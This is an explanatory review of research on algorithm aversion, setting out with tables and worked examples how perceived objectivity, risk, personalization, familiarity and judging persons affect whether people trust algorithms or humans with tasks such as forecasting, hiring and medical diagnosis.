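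One group rated the humans and another rated the algorithms, so nobody compared the two directly. If the people rating algorithms were less trusting in general, humans would be rated higher on more tasks, and 77% would be too high. The order of the gaps between human and machine would stay much the same, though, and explaining why tasks differ depends on that order.

Participants rated piloting a plane, diagnosing a disease, giving directions and analysing data among the most objective tasks. Predicting whether a joke is funny, choosing a gift, and recommending a romantic partner, a film or music were rated the least objective. The four exceptions that Michel and Siegrist name are all in the more objective half of the list, but so are driving a truck and recommending treatment for a disease, which aren't exceptions. People may be more likely to choose a machine for an objective task, but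 objectivity alone clearly isn't enough.

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, a summary of their research for marketers, argue that a task's objectivity matters because people credit machines with logic but not with emotion or intuition. Someone who would choose a gift by feel therefore expects a machine to choose badly. If this is right, objectivity affects trust by changing how well people expect the machine to do, and trust should rise when people come to see the task as more objective or the machine as more capable of emotion or intuition.

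### Four advertisements on Facebook

Castelo and colleagues also ran a field experiment with four Facebook advertisements, two for dating advice and two for financial advice. In each pair, one advertisement offered advice from a human and the other offered advice from an algorithm. The table gives the share of people who clicked.

| Advertisement | Human adviser | Algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dating advice | 2.1% | 0.5% |
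| Financial advice | 1.8% | 1.6% |

Out of every 1,000 people who saw an advertisement for dating advice, about 21 clicked if the adviser was human and 5 if it was an algorithm. For financial advice, the figures were 18 and 16, which the researchers treat as no difference.

In a University of Chicago master's thesis, Zhang objects that experiments on Facebook lack ordinary random assignment because Facebook's software determines who sees each advertisement. If older users clicked on the advertisement for the human dating adviser early on, the software could show it to more older users, and the click rate would climb without anyone changing their mind about algorithms. Targeting would need a large effect to produce a fourfold difference, but four advertisements are too few to rule it out.

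Dating advice and financial advice differ in more than objectivity. A dating coach also listens sympathetically, and people might want that even if they thought an algorithm's advice was just as good.

### Changing how the task or the machine looks

Any comparison of dating with finance has this problem, so Castelo and colleagues ran another Facebook test that kept the task the same and changed the description. Both advertisements offered dating advice from an algorithm, but one added that, according to studies, objective and quantifiable data are the best guide to whom to date. More people clicked on that one. However, the added text not only presented dating as measurable but also claimed scientific support, which might help to sell almost anything.

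People considered algorithmic recommendations of films and romantic partners more reliable when the description stressed the benefits of quantitative analysis over intuition. When researchers gave participants evidence that an algorithm performs better, they were less likely to believe it for subjective tasks.

In a lab experiment on predicting a stock index, researchers varied how they described both the task and the algorithm. Some participants read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, while others read that feelings and intuition drive them. To make the algorithm seem more human-like, the researchers also told some participants that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. Higher scores below mean that people relied more on the algorithm.

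| | Share prices depend on numbers | Share prices depend on feelings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm seems less human-like | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Algorithm seems more human-like | 0.40 | 0.36 |

When the algorithm seemed less human-like, describing the stock market as a matter of feeling cut people's reliance on it almost in half. When the algorithm seemed more human-like, the gap in reliance shrank from 0.19 to 0.04, almost entirely because the people who had read about feelings relied on it more.

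This is the best evidence that perceived objectivity affects trust, because everyone was predicting the same kind of thing with the same kind of help. It doesn't show that people were irrational. If feelings drive share prices, a program that works with numbers probably will predict them less well, and someone who hears that algorithms can recognise emotions has some reason to trust the program more.

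The result also suggests that the objectivity effect should have weakened since 2019, because far more people have now seen software write songs and stories. Michel and Siegrist's survey doesn't settle whether it has. In March 2025, when people could already easily get creative work from a machine, the Swiss adults they surveyed wanted AI to do only about a third of the work of composing a song, and a smaller share for a novel.

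### Seventeen tasks in Switzerland

Michel and Siegrist's 923 respondents, aged 20 to 69, rated the same 17 tasks three times on a scale from 0 to 100. They first rated how objective each task is, then how much of it AI should do, and finally how high the risk would be if something went wrong. The last column is the estimate from a formula explained below the table.

| Task | AI involvement wanted | Want no AI at all (%) | Objectivity | Risk | Formula's estimate |
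| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searching for information | 67 | 2 | 59 | 40 | 51 |
| Making a weather forecast | 62 | 4 | 63 | 41 | 55 |
| Programming software | 62 | 4 | 62 | 52 | 47 |
| Grading a maths exam | 49 | 10 | 69 | 42 | 60 |
| Planning an investment to fit a risk preference | 48 | 7 | 53 | 63 | 29 |
| Writing a non-fiction book | 47 | 8 | 62 | 42 | 54 |
| Determining creditworthiness | 41 | 11 | 62 | 56 | 44 |
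| Investing your pension fund's money | 40 | 10 | 58 | 65 | 34 |
| Writing a newspaper article | 39 | 10 | 51 | 43 | 40 |
| Grading an essay | 33 | 14 | 51 | 44 | 40 |
| Composing a song | 33 | 17 | 33 | 25 | 34 |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 33 | 13 | 65 | 72 | 37 |
| Selecting a medical treatment | 31 | 15 | 59 | 71 | 31 |
| Writing a novel | 29 | 17 | 34 | 28 | 33 |
| Driving a car | 28 | 21 | 60 | 71 | 32 |
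| Selecting a job candidate | 26 | 18 | 52 | 53 | 35 |
| Delivering a court judgment | 22 | 24 | 63 | 71 | 35 |

Objectivity alone does not explain this table well. People saw a medical diagnosis as slightly more objective than a weather forecast (65 against 63), yet they wanted 62% AI involvement in the forecast and 33% in the diagnosis. The two tasks differ much more in risk, at 41 for the forecast and 72 for the diagnosis.

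Michel and Siegrist used a regression to estimate how much each feature counts when the other stays the same. With its risk coefficient corrected, it gives this formula:

AI involvement = 14.8 + 1.06 × objectivity − 0.655 × risk

The paper gives the risk coefficient as −0.07, which must be a misprint, because its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.09 to −0.22. The formula here uses the midpoint of that interval. Rerunning the regression on the paper's task averages gives almost the same value, −0.66. The abstract also mistakenly says that people want more AI for more subjective tasks, when the results show that they want more AI for more objective ones.

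For the two tasks, the formula gives:

weather forecast: 14.8 + 1.06 × 63.00 − 0.655 × 41.16 = 14.8 + 66.8 − 27.0 ≈ 55

medical diagnosis: 14.8 + 1.06 × 65.33 − 0.655 × 72.32 = 14.8 + 69.2 − 47.4 ≈ 37

The estimated gap between weather and diagnosis is 18 points, and the real gap is 29. Risk lowers the estimate for diagnosis by about 20 points, while objectivity raises it by 2 or 3, which slightly narrows the gap. The two features therefore account for about three fifths of the real gap, all of it through risk, and leave 11 points unexplained.

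Neither objectivity nor risk predicts much on its own. Across the 17 tasks, AI involvement correlates at about 0.36 with objectivity and −0.30 with risk, and chance could easily produce either correlation with so few tasks. The features matter more in combination because objective tasks also tend to be risky (the correlation is 0.57), so their effects partly cancel out. Composing a song, for example, is the most subjective task on the list, which makes it seem less fit for a machine, but also the least risky, which makes it seem more fit.

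Michel and Siegrist surveyed 923 people, but about only 17 tasks. Only the song and the novel scored below 50 on objectivity, and the objectivity result depends heavily on them. Without them, the objectivity coefficient drops from 1.06 to about 0.76 and is no longer statistically significant, while the risk coefficient changes little, to about −0.71. Michel and Siegrist recommend adding more subjective tasks, such as giving fashion advice.

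The regression also compares tasks, not people, so it doesn't show that someone who finds diagnosis more objective than her neighbour does will want more AI used in it.

Respondents may not all have meant the same thing by "objective". They rated a court judgment as objective as a weather forecast, at 63, and wanted 22% AI involvement in the judgment. Perhaps they meant that judges should be impartial, not that verdicts rest on measurements. The slider was labeled only "completely subjective" and "completely objective", so it couldn't separate the two meanings.

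### When a mistake is serious

An earlier survey of 100 tasks, *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do*, found less sign that risk matters. It asked about the harm an error would do, the chance of failure and the need to hold someone accountable. After correction for multiple tests, none of the three correlated significantly with how much people wanted to delegate. The strongest correlation was with the machine's perceived ability, at 0.52 for tasks people would do themselves and 0.59 for tasks they would ask someone else to do. People wanted to delegate less when a task called for social skills or creativity.

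The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. The 100-task survey analyzed each feature separately, and risk isn't significant in the Swiss data either when analyzed alone.

Comparing similar tasks within the 100-task survey gives a result closer to the Swiss one. On a scale from 1 (the human does it alone) to 4 (the AI does it alone), planning treatment scored 2.4 for flu and 1.6 for cancer. But only about five people rated each task, and they also thought the AI was less able to plan treatment for cancer than for flu. Surveys like this can't show whether people are reluctant to hand over a task because a mistake would be serious or because they expect the AI to make more mistakes.

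Filiz and colleagues removed that ambiguity by fixing the machine's ability. In November 2020, 143 students at Ostfalia University in Germany imagined running a business and chose whether an algorithm or human experts would carry out a service for customers. Each student saw one of six services and rated how serious a failure would be, from 0 to 10. The known success rates (70% for the algorithm, 60% for the humans) and the payment were the same for all six.

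| Service | Seriousness (0–10) | Chose the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluating MRI scans | 9.4 | 54% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 52% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 45% |
| Choosing recipes for meal boxes | 7.9 | 61% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.3 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 76% |

People chose the algorithm less often when the decision was more serious. In the three most serious scenarios, 51% chose it, compared with 71% in the other three. Each extra point of seriousness lowered the chance of choosing the algorithm by 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 7.3. The researchers had expected people to think harder about serious decisions and so to choose the algorithm, which was the better option, more often.

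If a business followed these choices for 1,000 MRI scans, it would send 54% of them to the algorithm and get about 654 right. Using the algorithm for all of them would get 700 right. The same calculation for 1,000 weather forecasts gives 676 right, so people's reluctance to use the algorithm would lead to 46 more errors on the scans but only 24 more on the forecasts. Filiz and colleagues call this the "tragedy of algorithm aversion".

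Each scenario had only 22 to 25 students, so the differences between single scenarios are unreliable. The comparison between the serious and less serious groups is more reliable. The students may also have considered real-life reasons that didn't apply in the experiment, where success depended only on drawing a card. For example, a business owner whose software misses a tumour could face angry patients and a lawsuit, and might expect more sympathy if a doctor had missed it. That would be a sensible reason to choose doctors in real life.

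The dating result is surprising given the Facebook experiment. Three quarters of the students left matchmaking to the algorithm, about as many as left weather forecasting to it. The students knew the algorithm was better, while the Facebook users knew nothing about its accuracy. This difference fits the idea that people avoid algorithms for subjective tasks mainly because they expect poor results. But the students were also choosing for customers, and people might be fussier about their own dates.

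Experiments on stakes have had mixed results. Filiz and colleagues cite one by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, which varied how serious the consequences of an algorithm's error were, such as wrongly denying someone a job or a loan, and found no effect on aversion. Participants didn't learn that the algorithm was better and had no money at stake. *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026) again found in the laboratory that people were less willing to use a clearly better algorithm when the decision was particularly important. Two of its four researchers had also worked on the experiment with the 143 students, so an independent team still needs to repeat the result.

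### When the answer has to suit one person

People might want a human's help with a gift or a date even though little can go wrong, so stakes don't explain that preference. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, predict that people will prefer AI only if they think that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't need a personal approach. They expect people to prefer a human otherwise.

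Weather forecasting meets both conditions. Medical diagnosis could fail the second, even for someone who thinks software is better at it, because patients may feel that their case isn't like everyone else's. Michel and Siegrist suggest that this worry, called uniqueness neglect, may help explain the low scores for medicine in their survey. It might account for some of the 11 points of the gap between the forecast and the diagnosis that objectivity and risk don't explain, but they didn't ask respondents about personal fit.

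Qin and colleagues tested their idea with a meta-analysis, combining the results of 163 studies that compared preferences for AI with preferences for humans. The studies had more than 80,000 participants in total. People did tend to favour AI where it seemed more capable and the task didn't seem to need personalization, and to favour humans elsewhere.

According to MIT Sloan, a group of coders rated each setting for capability and personalization afterwards, rather than the participants in those 163 studies. Coders are a reasonable stand-in for the public on the weather, but may not be on investment advice, which some people see as a calculation and others as a conversation about their own retirement. Coders may also rate a task as personal partly because they know that people dislike having machines do it, which would make the theory look better than it is.

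A comparison between studies is weaker evidence than an experiment. A study of AI doctors differs from one of AI sales forecasts in many ways besides personalization, including how serious an error would be. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* lists some other differences the researchers checked, such as whether the AI was a physical robot or just software, and whether the study measured behaviour or attitudes. These checks help, but they can't separate features that nearly always occur together.

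The two conditions also don't explain some results. Dating seems about as personal as a service can be, yet most students in Filiz and colleagues' study chose the algorithm for it. Their choices also varied with how serious a failure would be, even though the algorithm's advantage was always 10 points. The stakes probably matter too, along with capability and personal fit.

Two more meta-analyses support parts of this picture. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (Cohen's d = −0.21). This means that a random person judging the AI would be more favourable than a random person judging the human about 44 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. The aversion varied with the domain and with what researchers called the AI, and Zehnle and colleagues argue that it often results from how researchers study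 it. *From Tools to Agents*, which draws on 287 results from more than 119,000 people, identifies capability as one of the key characteristics of AI that affect whether people accept it.

### Tasks that computers already do

People are used to seeing computers do many of the tasks that look objective. They may trust machines with these tasks out of habit, and objectivity may have little to do with it. The four exceptions in Castelo and colleagues' first study fit this explanation. Computers have forecast the weather and analysed data for decades, and most people have followed directions from a phone. Castelo and colleagues found that people rely more on algorithms for a task when they already have experience with algorithms for that task. Michel and Siegrist make a similar observation about forecasts and data analysis, which people typically can't do without a computer.

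In the Swiss data, people wanted about 15 points more AI involvement in searching for information and in programming than the formula estimates, and 19 points more in planning an investment. Computers are already common in all three, which may be part of the reason.

Causation could also run the other way, with people coming to see a task as objective because computers do it. Before computers forecast the weather, a farmer who predicted rain from the sky and the ache in his knee might not have called forecasting objective.

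But familiarity can't explain the results of the stock index experiment. The researchers assigned participants to read about either numbers or feelings, so the two groups should have been about equally used to computers predicting share prices. Perceived objectivity therefore has some effect of its own, but the effect probably looks larger than it is in studies that compare different tasks.

Habit seems to matter more than objectivity when people let an algorithm recommend films. Recommending a film ranks next to last for objectivity on Castelo and colleagues' list, yet they cite Netflix as an example of people coming to rely on a familiar algorithm.

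Filiz and colleagues also tested whether familiarity with the task itself matters. They grouped driving, recipes and the weather as everyday matters and compared them with scans, case files and matchmaking. Students chose the algorithm 63% of the time for the everyday group and 59% for the other, which is no real difference. Filiz and colleagues cite research suggesting that professional experience may even increase aversion to algorithms, both among sales agents and among radiologists, who were compared with less experienced emergency doctors.

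Habit doesn't obviously explain some of the formula's other errors. People wanted 13 points less AI involvement in court judgments than the formula estimates, 9 points less in choosing job candidates and 11 points less in grading maths exams. The maths exam is the oddest case, because respondents rated it the most objective of the 17 tasks and not especially risky, and a computer can easily check sums. But like the other two tasks, grading involves judging a person, which may explain why people wanted less AI involvement.

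## Predicting events and judging persons

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of research on people and AI, reports that people accept AI more readily for calculation, optimisation and prediction than for healthcare, criminal justice or moral evaluation. The public may prefer machines for predictions and people for judgments, but some tasks involve both. For example, when a parole board uses a program to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, the program is making a prediction in a criminal justice case.

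The tasks Langer and colleagues asked about differ in whether the machine predicts something or judges something that already exists, and in whether it deals with a person. A score above 3 favours the machine.

| | Events and things | Persons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting | Weather 3.78; spread of infectious diseases 3.61 | Reoffending 2.55 |
| Judging | Hazards on the road 3.24; X-rays and MRI scans 3.13 | Job interviews 2.06; mental illness 1.94 |

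Reoffending scores well below the weather and slightly below medical diagnosis, so people don't trust machines with predictions in general. Prediction does seem to help a little, since the average score is about 0.5 points higher for predicting than for judging in both columns. But the average is about 1.2 points lower for persons than for events and things in both rows, so whether a task is about a person matters more than twice as much as whether it involves predicting or judging.

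Someone else might sort the tasks differently. Shopping recommendations (3.01) arguably predict what a person will like, and evaluating applicants' documents (2.66) is a way of judging the applicants. Adding both to the "persons" column reduces the gap between the columns to 0.9–1.0 points, which is still larger than the gap between the rows. With so few tasks in each cell, the exact sizes of these gaps don't mean much.

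Differences in stakes don't explain the table either. Langer and colleagues collected their data during the Covid-19 pandemic, when a bad forecast of how a disease would spread could obviously lead to deaths, yet people still rated machines better than humans at making such forecasts.

### Faces are the exception

Identifying faces and drawing up shift schedules both concern people, yet they score almost as high as forecasting the weather. The public's doubt seems to be about whether a machine can tell what somebody is like, rather than about all tasks involving people. A program that matches a face to a passport identifies the traveller but does not judge whether she is honest or depressed.

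Face identification also has a right answer that someone can usually check at once. An employer who interviews ten people and hires one never finds out how well the other nine would have done the job. It can take years to learn whether a released prisoner reoffends, and no one learns whether those kept in prison would have.

A more ordinary explanation for the score is that many respondents had probably unlocked a phone with their face and knew that it worked. One task can't show which of these reasons matters most.

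### Four decisions at work

Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, compared reactions to human and algorithmic managers. In September 2016, 228 US adults each read about one workplace decision, made by a manager in half of the stories and by an algorithm without human intervention in the other half.

Lee chose two tasks that need "mechanical" skills and two that need "human" skills. In the first two stories, the decision-maker tells a factory worker which machine component to check, using data on how often parts wear out, or calls a barista in to work at a few hours' notice because the café expects more customers. In the other two, it picks the best applicants for an engineering job from their CVs and personal statements, or rates a call-centre worker from the content and tone of his calls.

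Lee first tested these labels with 21 people, who rated who would do each task better, from 1 (algorithms) to 3 (human managers). Assigning checks averaged 1.4 and scheduling 1.65, while hiring averaged 2.5 and evaluation 2.9.

In the main experiment, participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how much they trusted the decision-maker to make good decisions.

| Decision | Fairness: manager / algorithm | Trust: manager / algorithm |
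| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigning maintenance checks | 6.21 / 5.90 | 5.33 / 5.52 |
| Scheduling shifts | 3.96 / 3.61 | 3.66 / 3.29 |
| Choosing job applicants | 5.78 / 4.20 | 5.37 / 3.55 |
| Evaluating a worker | 6.11 / 3.39 | 5.00 / 2.48 |

For the two mechanical tasks, the differences between manager and algorithm were small enough to be due to chance. People disliked how the barista was treated, whether by a manager or an algorithm, because of the short notice. For hiring and evaluation, the algorithm scored much worse than the manager on both measures.

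Lee expected algorithms to seem fairer than managers at hiring and evaluation, because they follow the same procedure every time and have no favourites. A few participants made that argument. Far more said that an algorithm lacks intuition, looks for keywords, or misses qualities that can't be measured, such as having the right personality for a job. Others found the idea insulting, and one wrote that the applicant "would feel like a machine being chosen by a machine". Participants trusted the manager mainly because hiring and evaluating people was his job, so they assumed he was qualified.

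The experiment is consistent with the idea that people resist machines judging persons, but it doesn't isolate that idea. The factory decision is about which component is likely to fail, and the call-centre decision is about how good a worker is. Lee's pilot showed that people also think algorithms make one of these decisions better than the other. Participants might have objected to a machine judging a person at all, or they might just have expected it to judge badly.

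### The same stories with other names

Langer and colleagues reran two of Lee's stories, one about assigning checks and one about evaluating a worker, with 622 people. Each person read one story, in which the decision-maker was either a manager or a system called by one of six names. The table gives the average trust ratings on the same 1-to-7 scale.

| Decision-maker | Assigning checks | Evaluating a worker |
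| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager | 5.38 | 4.61 |
| Computer program | 5.28 | 2.66 |
| Robot | 5.14 | 3.04 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.94 | 2.48 |
| Automated system | 4.86 | 2.77 |
| Algorithm | 4.73 | 3.06 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.60 | 3.67 |

The result for evaluation held under every name. People trusted the system significantly less than the manager and thought its decision less fair. On average, the systems scored about 1.7 points below the manager on trust.

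Langer and colleagues only partly replicated Lee's result for assigning checks. Like Lee, they found that people thought the decision equally fair whether a manager or a system made it. But people trusted the manager significantly more than four of the six systems, including the "algorithm", the term Lee had used. Trust in the "computer program" and the "robot" did not differ significantly from trust in the manager. If the study had used only one name, the choice of name would have determined whether it confirmed or contradicted Lee's finding on trust.

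These differences are small, about half a point on average, so the main contrast between the two tasks remains. People trust a machine slightly less than a manager to identify which part needs checking, and far less to evaluate how well someone works.

The names also mattered more for evaluating workers, where trust in the systems varied by 1.2 points, than for assigning checks, where it varied by 0.7. "Sophisticated statistical model" was the most trusted system for evaluation and the least trusted for assigning checks. Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that people find it strange for a machine to evaluate a worker, so they pay more attention to any clue about what kind of machine it is.

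Not every study of machines judging people finds resistance. Langer and colleagues cite an experiment on university admissions by Marcinkowski and colleagues, in which participants preferred "AI technology" to a human. The wording may explain part of the difference from Lee's hiring result. People may also think of admissions as a matter of grades, which a machine can obviously compare.

### Which jokes a friend will find funny

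Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of recommendations*, chose to study predictions of what makes somebody laugh because people should have many advantages over a machine at this task. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described one of their experiments in the Valley News (2016). The researchers recruited 61 pairs of visitors, mostly friends or relatives, at a Chicago museum. Each visitor rated the same 12 jokes, then saw four of their partner's ratings and guessed the other eight.

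The researchers' recommender system made the same guesses. It used 454 people's ratings of those jokes to model how someone's ratings of any four jokes relate to their ratings of the rest. Suppose people who like two particular puns and hate a joke about lawyers usually like a third pun. The system will then predict that a visitor with those tastes will like it too.

The visitors guessed fairly well, but the system did better, even though the visitors had the same four ratings and usually knew their partner well. In further contests with thousands of people, the system outperformed strangers, friends and family every time.

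People were still reluctant to rely on the system. Yeomans and colleagues found that this was partly because people think they understand how a human recommends a joke. Your sister, for example, might remember what you laughed at last Christmas, but it's much harder to imagine what a program does with four numbers.

This is useful evidence because, unlike in a job interview, little can go wrong when recommending a joke, and you can check the result immediately by asking the person whether they laughed. Yet people preferred human recommenders, so neither high stakes nor the lack of a checkable answer can be the whole reason for preferring humans. The preference may have been reasonable, however, for anyone who didn't know how well the system had done.

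### A chance of being exactly right

Some people prefer a human even when they accept that an algorithm is more accurate on average. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) attribute this to what they call diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that people care a lot about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one, but little about the difference between a bad forecast and a slightly worse one.

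Suppose a teacher and a formula each predict the exam marks of two pupils. The formula is 4 points off both times. The teacher gets one pupil's mark exactly right and is 10 points off on the other. The formula's average error is 4 points and the teacher's is 5, so the formula is more accurate.

Someone with diminishing sensitivity doesn't count errors that way. A simple way to model this, which Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, uses, is a penalty that grows more slowly than the error:

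penalty = error^α, with α between 0 and 1

With α = 0.5, the penalty is the square root of the error.

| Forecaster | Errors | Average error | Penalties | Average penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula | 4 and 4 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| Teacher | 0 and 10 | 5 | 0 and 3.16 | 1.58 |

By this measure the teacher does better, because one perfect forecast outweighs one terrible one. Going from 0 to 2 points off adds 1.41 to the penalty, while going from 10 to 12 adds only 0.30. In this example, anyone with an α below about 0.76 will prefer the teacher.

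Now suppose marks are easy to predict and the formula gets both pupils exactly right. Its average penalty is 0, so nobody has a reason to choose the teacher. An algorithm therefore loses its appeal as outcomes become harder to predict, even if it is still the best forecaster available.

Dietvorst and Bharti tested this in nine studies with 4,820 participants. *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article from the University of Chicago's business school, describes some of these studies, in which people forecast outcomes of varying uncertainty and chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. As uncertainty rose, more people chose their own, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect. Dietvorst describes human forecasters as "a little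 worse on average, but they could do anything".

The hope that a person can forecast perfectly is often mistaken, since uncertainty makes perfect forecasts harder for people too. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* describes a 1986 idea from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn that fits this hope: people believe that algorithms are bound to err but humans are capable of perfection.

Being bad with numbers doesn't seem to explain this choice. In one of Dietvorst's 2025 studies, 250 people saw how many spotted petals 35 flowers had, from none to five, and predicted the number on the next flower. The mean was 3.2, but 68% guessed 5 or close to it, because 5 was the most common number. In two similar studies that included a short numeracy test, people who scored higher were more likely to choose the most common value.

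Diminishing sensitivity can't explain the whole ranking of tasks, because the weather is uncertain too. It may matter more when the task is judging a person, because people can easily imagine a human getting that judgment exactly right. An interviewer may feel that she knew within a minute that someone was perfect for the job, whereas hardly anyone thinks a human forecaster just knows that it will rain on Thursday. Dietvorst and Bharti didn't test that explanation.

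What people demand of a machine would also matter. Chicago Booth describes another study in which participants stuck with human forecasting, even though they believed the algorithm would do better, once they learned that it usually missed their performance goal. They judged the algorithm against that goal, when it would have been more useful to compare it with human forecasting.

### Intuition, respect and right answers

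At least three things could explain why people resist machines that judge persons. They may think the job needs intuition, which a machine lacks. They may find it disrespectful to turn a person into numbers. Or they may think these judgments have no right answer, so no one could show that the machine is better.

The most common explanation in Lee's comments, intuition, is a belief about ability. The evidence on accuracy doesn't support that belief well. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average. People must also have something besides intuition in mind, because they rate machines above humans at identifying faces, even though recognising a friend's face is about as intuitive as anything people do.

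Greater accuracy wouldn't answer the objection that being judged by a machine is disrespectful. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) titled their study of how just people find algorithmic decisions *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*. Someone who feels this way could accept that a program picks better recruits than people do and still resent being judged by it.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to fix the machine's accuracy and tell people what it is, as Filiz and colleagues did. Most of their students chose the algorithm for matchmaking, which they should have avoided if they found it offensive in itself for a machine to judge persons. They chose it less often for criminal case files than for MRI scans, which are just as serious and don't involve judging anyone's character. The gap was only 9 percentage points, which could easily be chance with so few students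 per task.

This suggests that much of the resistance comes from doubts about ability, though the students might have felt more insulted if the algorithm had been judging them.

In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) tried to separate beliefs about ability from a plain dislike of choosing algorithms. Participants evaluated answers to objective and subjective economics questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They didn't systematically favour the human answers. So people don't necessarily reject a machine's answer to a subjective question, at least when the answer isn't about a particular person.

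Lie detection involves judging a person, and there is a right answer. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes an experiment in which about 370 participants responded to an AI model's assessments of whether people were lying. Participants tended to depart further from the assessments if they thought that the average human was better than the AI at spotting lies (a correlation of 0.29) or that they themselves were better (0.34). These beliefs leave most of the variation in how people used the assessments unexplained. Disagreeing with the AI could also have led people to conclude that it was bad at the task.

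Being judged by a human isn't always more respectful than being judged by a machine. In the three studies in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), 63% to 76% of participants chose to share an emotional experience with a chatbot instead of a person. The researchers had predicted that people would see humans as more supportive but more judgmental, and that those who chose the AI would be the ones who cared about not being judged.

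In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (2026), Abel, Dawi and colleagues measured how hard people work when a machine evaluates them. They recruited 1,491 US volunteers to write fundraising messages for a charity that fights hunger, and randomly assigned either humans or AI to evaluate the messages. AI evaluation reduced effort by 11% to 14% among volunteers who weren't very committed to the cause. These volunteers may have expected the AI to miss good work, or wanted a human to notice it. Volunteers who cared strongly about the cause worked just as hard under either evaluator, presumably because their main aim was to help the charity.

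## Why people want a doctor to diagnose and choose treatment

People have less confidence in machines as a doctor's work moves from reading measurements to judging patients. In Langer and colleagues' study, respondents rated machines about as good as humans at reading scans, worse at making a diagnosis and slightly worse still at recommending a treatment.

Suppose a scan shows a shadow on a singer's lung. Its size doesn't depend on who she is, but to diagnose it, someone has to consider the scan along with her cough, her medicines and an infection she half remembers from childhood. To choose a treatment, someone also has to find out what she wants, since an operation might give her the best chance of a long life but leave her short of breath on stage. No measurement can settle whether that is worth it. And if the operation goes badly, she will want someone to take responsibility.

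Each step gives the patient another reason to want a doctor, but the step from scan to diagnosis seems to matter most, since it accounts for about four fifths of the drop in ratings between reading scans and recommending treatment. Michel and Siegrist's Swiss respondents thought choosing a treatment was less objective than making a diagnosis, yet they wanted almost the same AI involvement in both. Perhaps people care more about having someone weigh the whole case than about who chooses between values. Or perhaps they already picture a doctor's advice when they hear "diagnosis".

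When the question is only what an image shows, people resist machines very little. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), 46 people looked at X-rays of limbs and agreed or disagreed with advice on whether a bone was broken. The advice supposedly came from an AI for half of the experiment and from other participants for the rest. People accepted the AI's advice as often as the human advice, but took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to it. A second experiment, in which the human advice supposedly came from expert radiologists, had the same main findings. The researchers' model of the decision suggests that people were more cautious with the AI, not that they thought it less reliable.

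### The worry about being an average case

In *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge showed that people resist machine care even when it is as good as a doctor's. They proposed that the cause is uniqueness neglect, the worry that a machine will miss what is particular to them.

In one study, people said how much they would pay to switch from a machine to an equally accurate human, or from a human to an equally accurate machine. If only accuracy mattered to them, they would pay nothing to switch in either direction. They were willing to pay more to switch to the human.

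In three further studies, people rated their preference between two providers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference. The first provider was always human. The second was either another human or a computer, and it was as accurate as the first, slightly more accurate or much more accurate. When a human and a computer were equally accurate, people tended to prefer the human. The table gives the average ratings when the computer was more accurate, and ratings above 4 favour the computer.

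| Service | Computer slightly better | Computer much better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screening for skin cancer | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Judging how urgent an emergency is | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Implanting a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

People preferred the computer when it was better, but their preference for a better human over a worse one was stronger. Longoni and colleagues used "resistance" to mean this difference.

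Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) objected that this description could mislead, because people had preferred the machine whenever it outperformed the human. Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never claimed people always want a human, only that people weigh their preference for one against accuracy and price. Pezzo and Beckstead welcomed the clarification, but warned that other researchers might still cite the work as showing that people reject machines however accurate they are.

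A hypothetical patient gives a provider one point for each percentage point of accuracy, plus four points if the provider is human. A doctor who is right 90% of the time scores 94, and a program that is right 92% of the time scores 92. He chooses the doctor even though the program is more accurate, which is algorithm aversion in the strict sense. If the program were right 96% of the time, it would score 96 and he would choose it.

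The averages in the table suggest that the machine's advantage outweighed most participants' preference for a human, but averages can hide a large minority. In Filiz and colleagues' experiment, 46% of the students chose human experts to evaluate MRI scans, even though they knew the algorithm was better.

In another study by Longoni and colleagues, people chose repeatedly among three providers that differed in price, accuracy and whether they were human. Judging by these choices, being human mattered most, with accuracy a close second and price a distant third. This order depends on the options offered, since accuracy would surely have mattered more if some providers had been very inaccurate.

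Several studies tested whether this resistance is caused by uniqueness neglect, the worry that a machine will overlook what is unique about a patient. People who saw themselves as more unique resisted more. In another study, this worry statistically accounted for the preference for a human. Resistance disappeared when the machine's care was described as personalized, when people were choosing for someone else, and when the machine only supported a human's decision.

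The experiments that removed people's resistance are the best evidence, because they changed the conditions and measured the effect. But each result has another possible explanation. Calling care "personalized" may make it sound better in general. People may want a doctor to make the final decision to consider their circumstances, but also to catch the machine's mistakes and take the blame for them.

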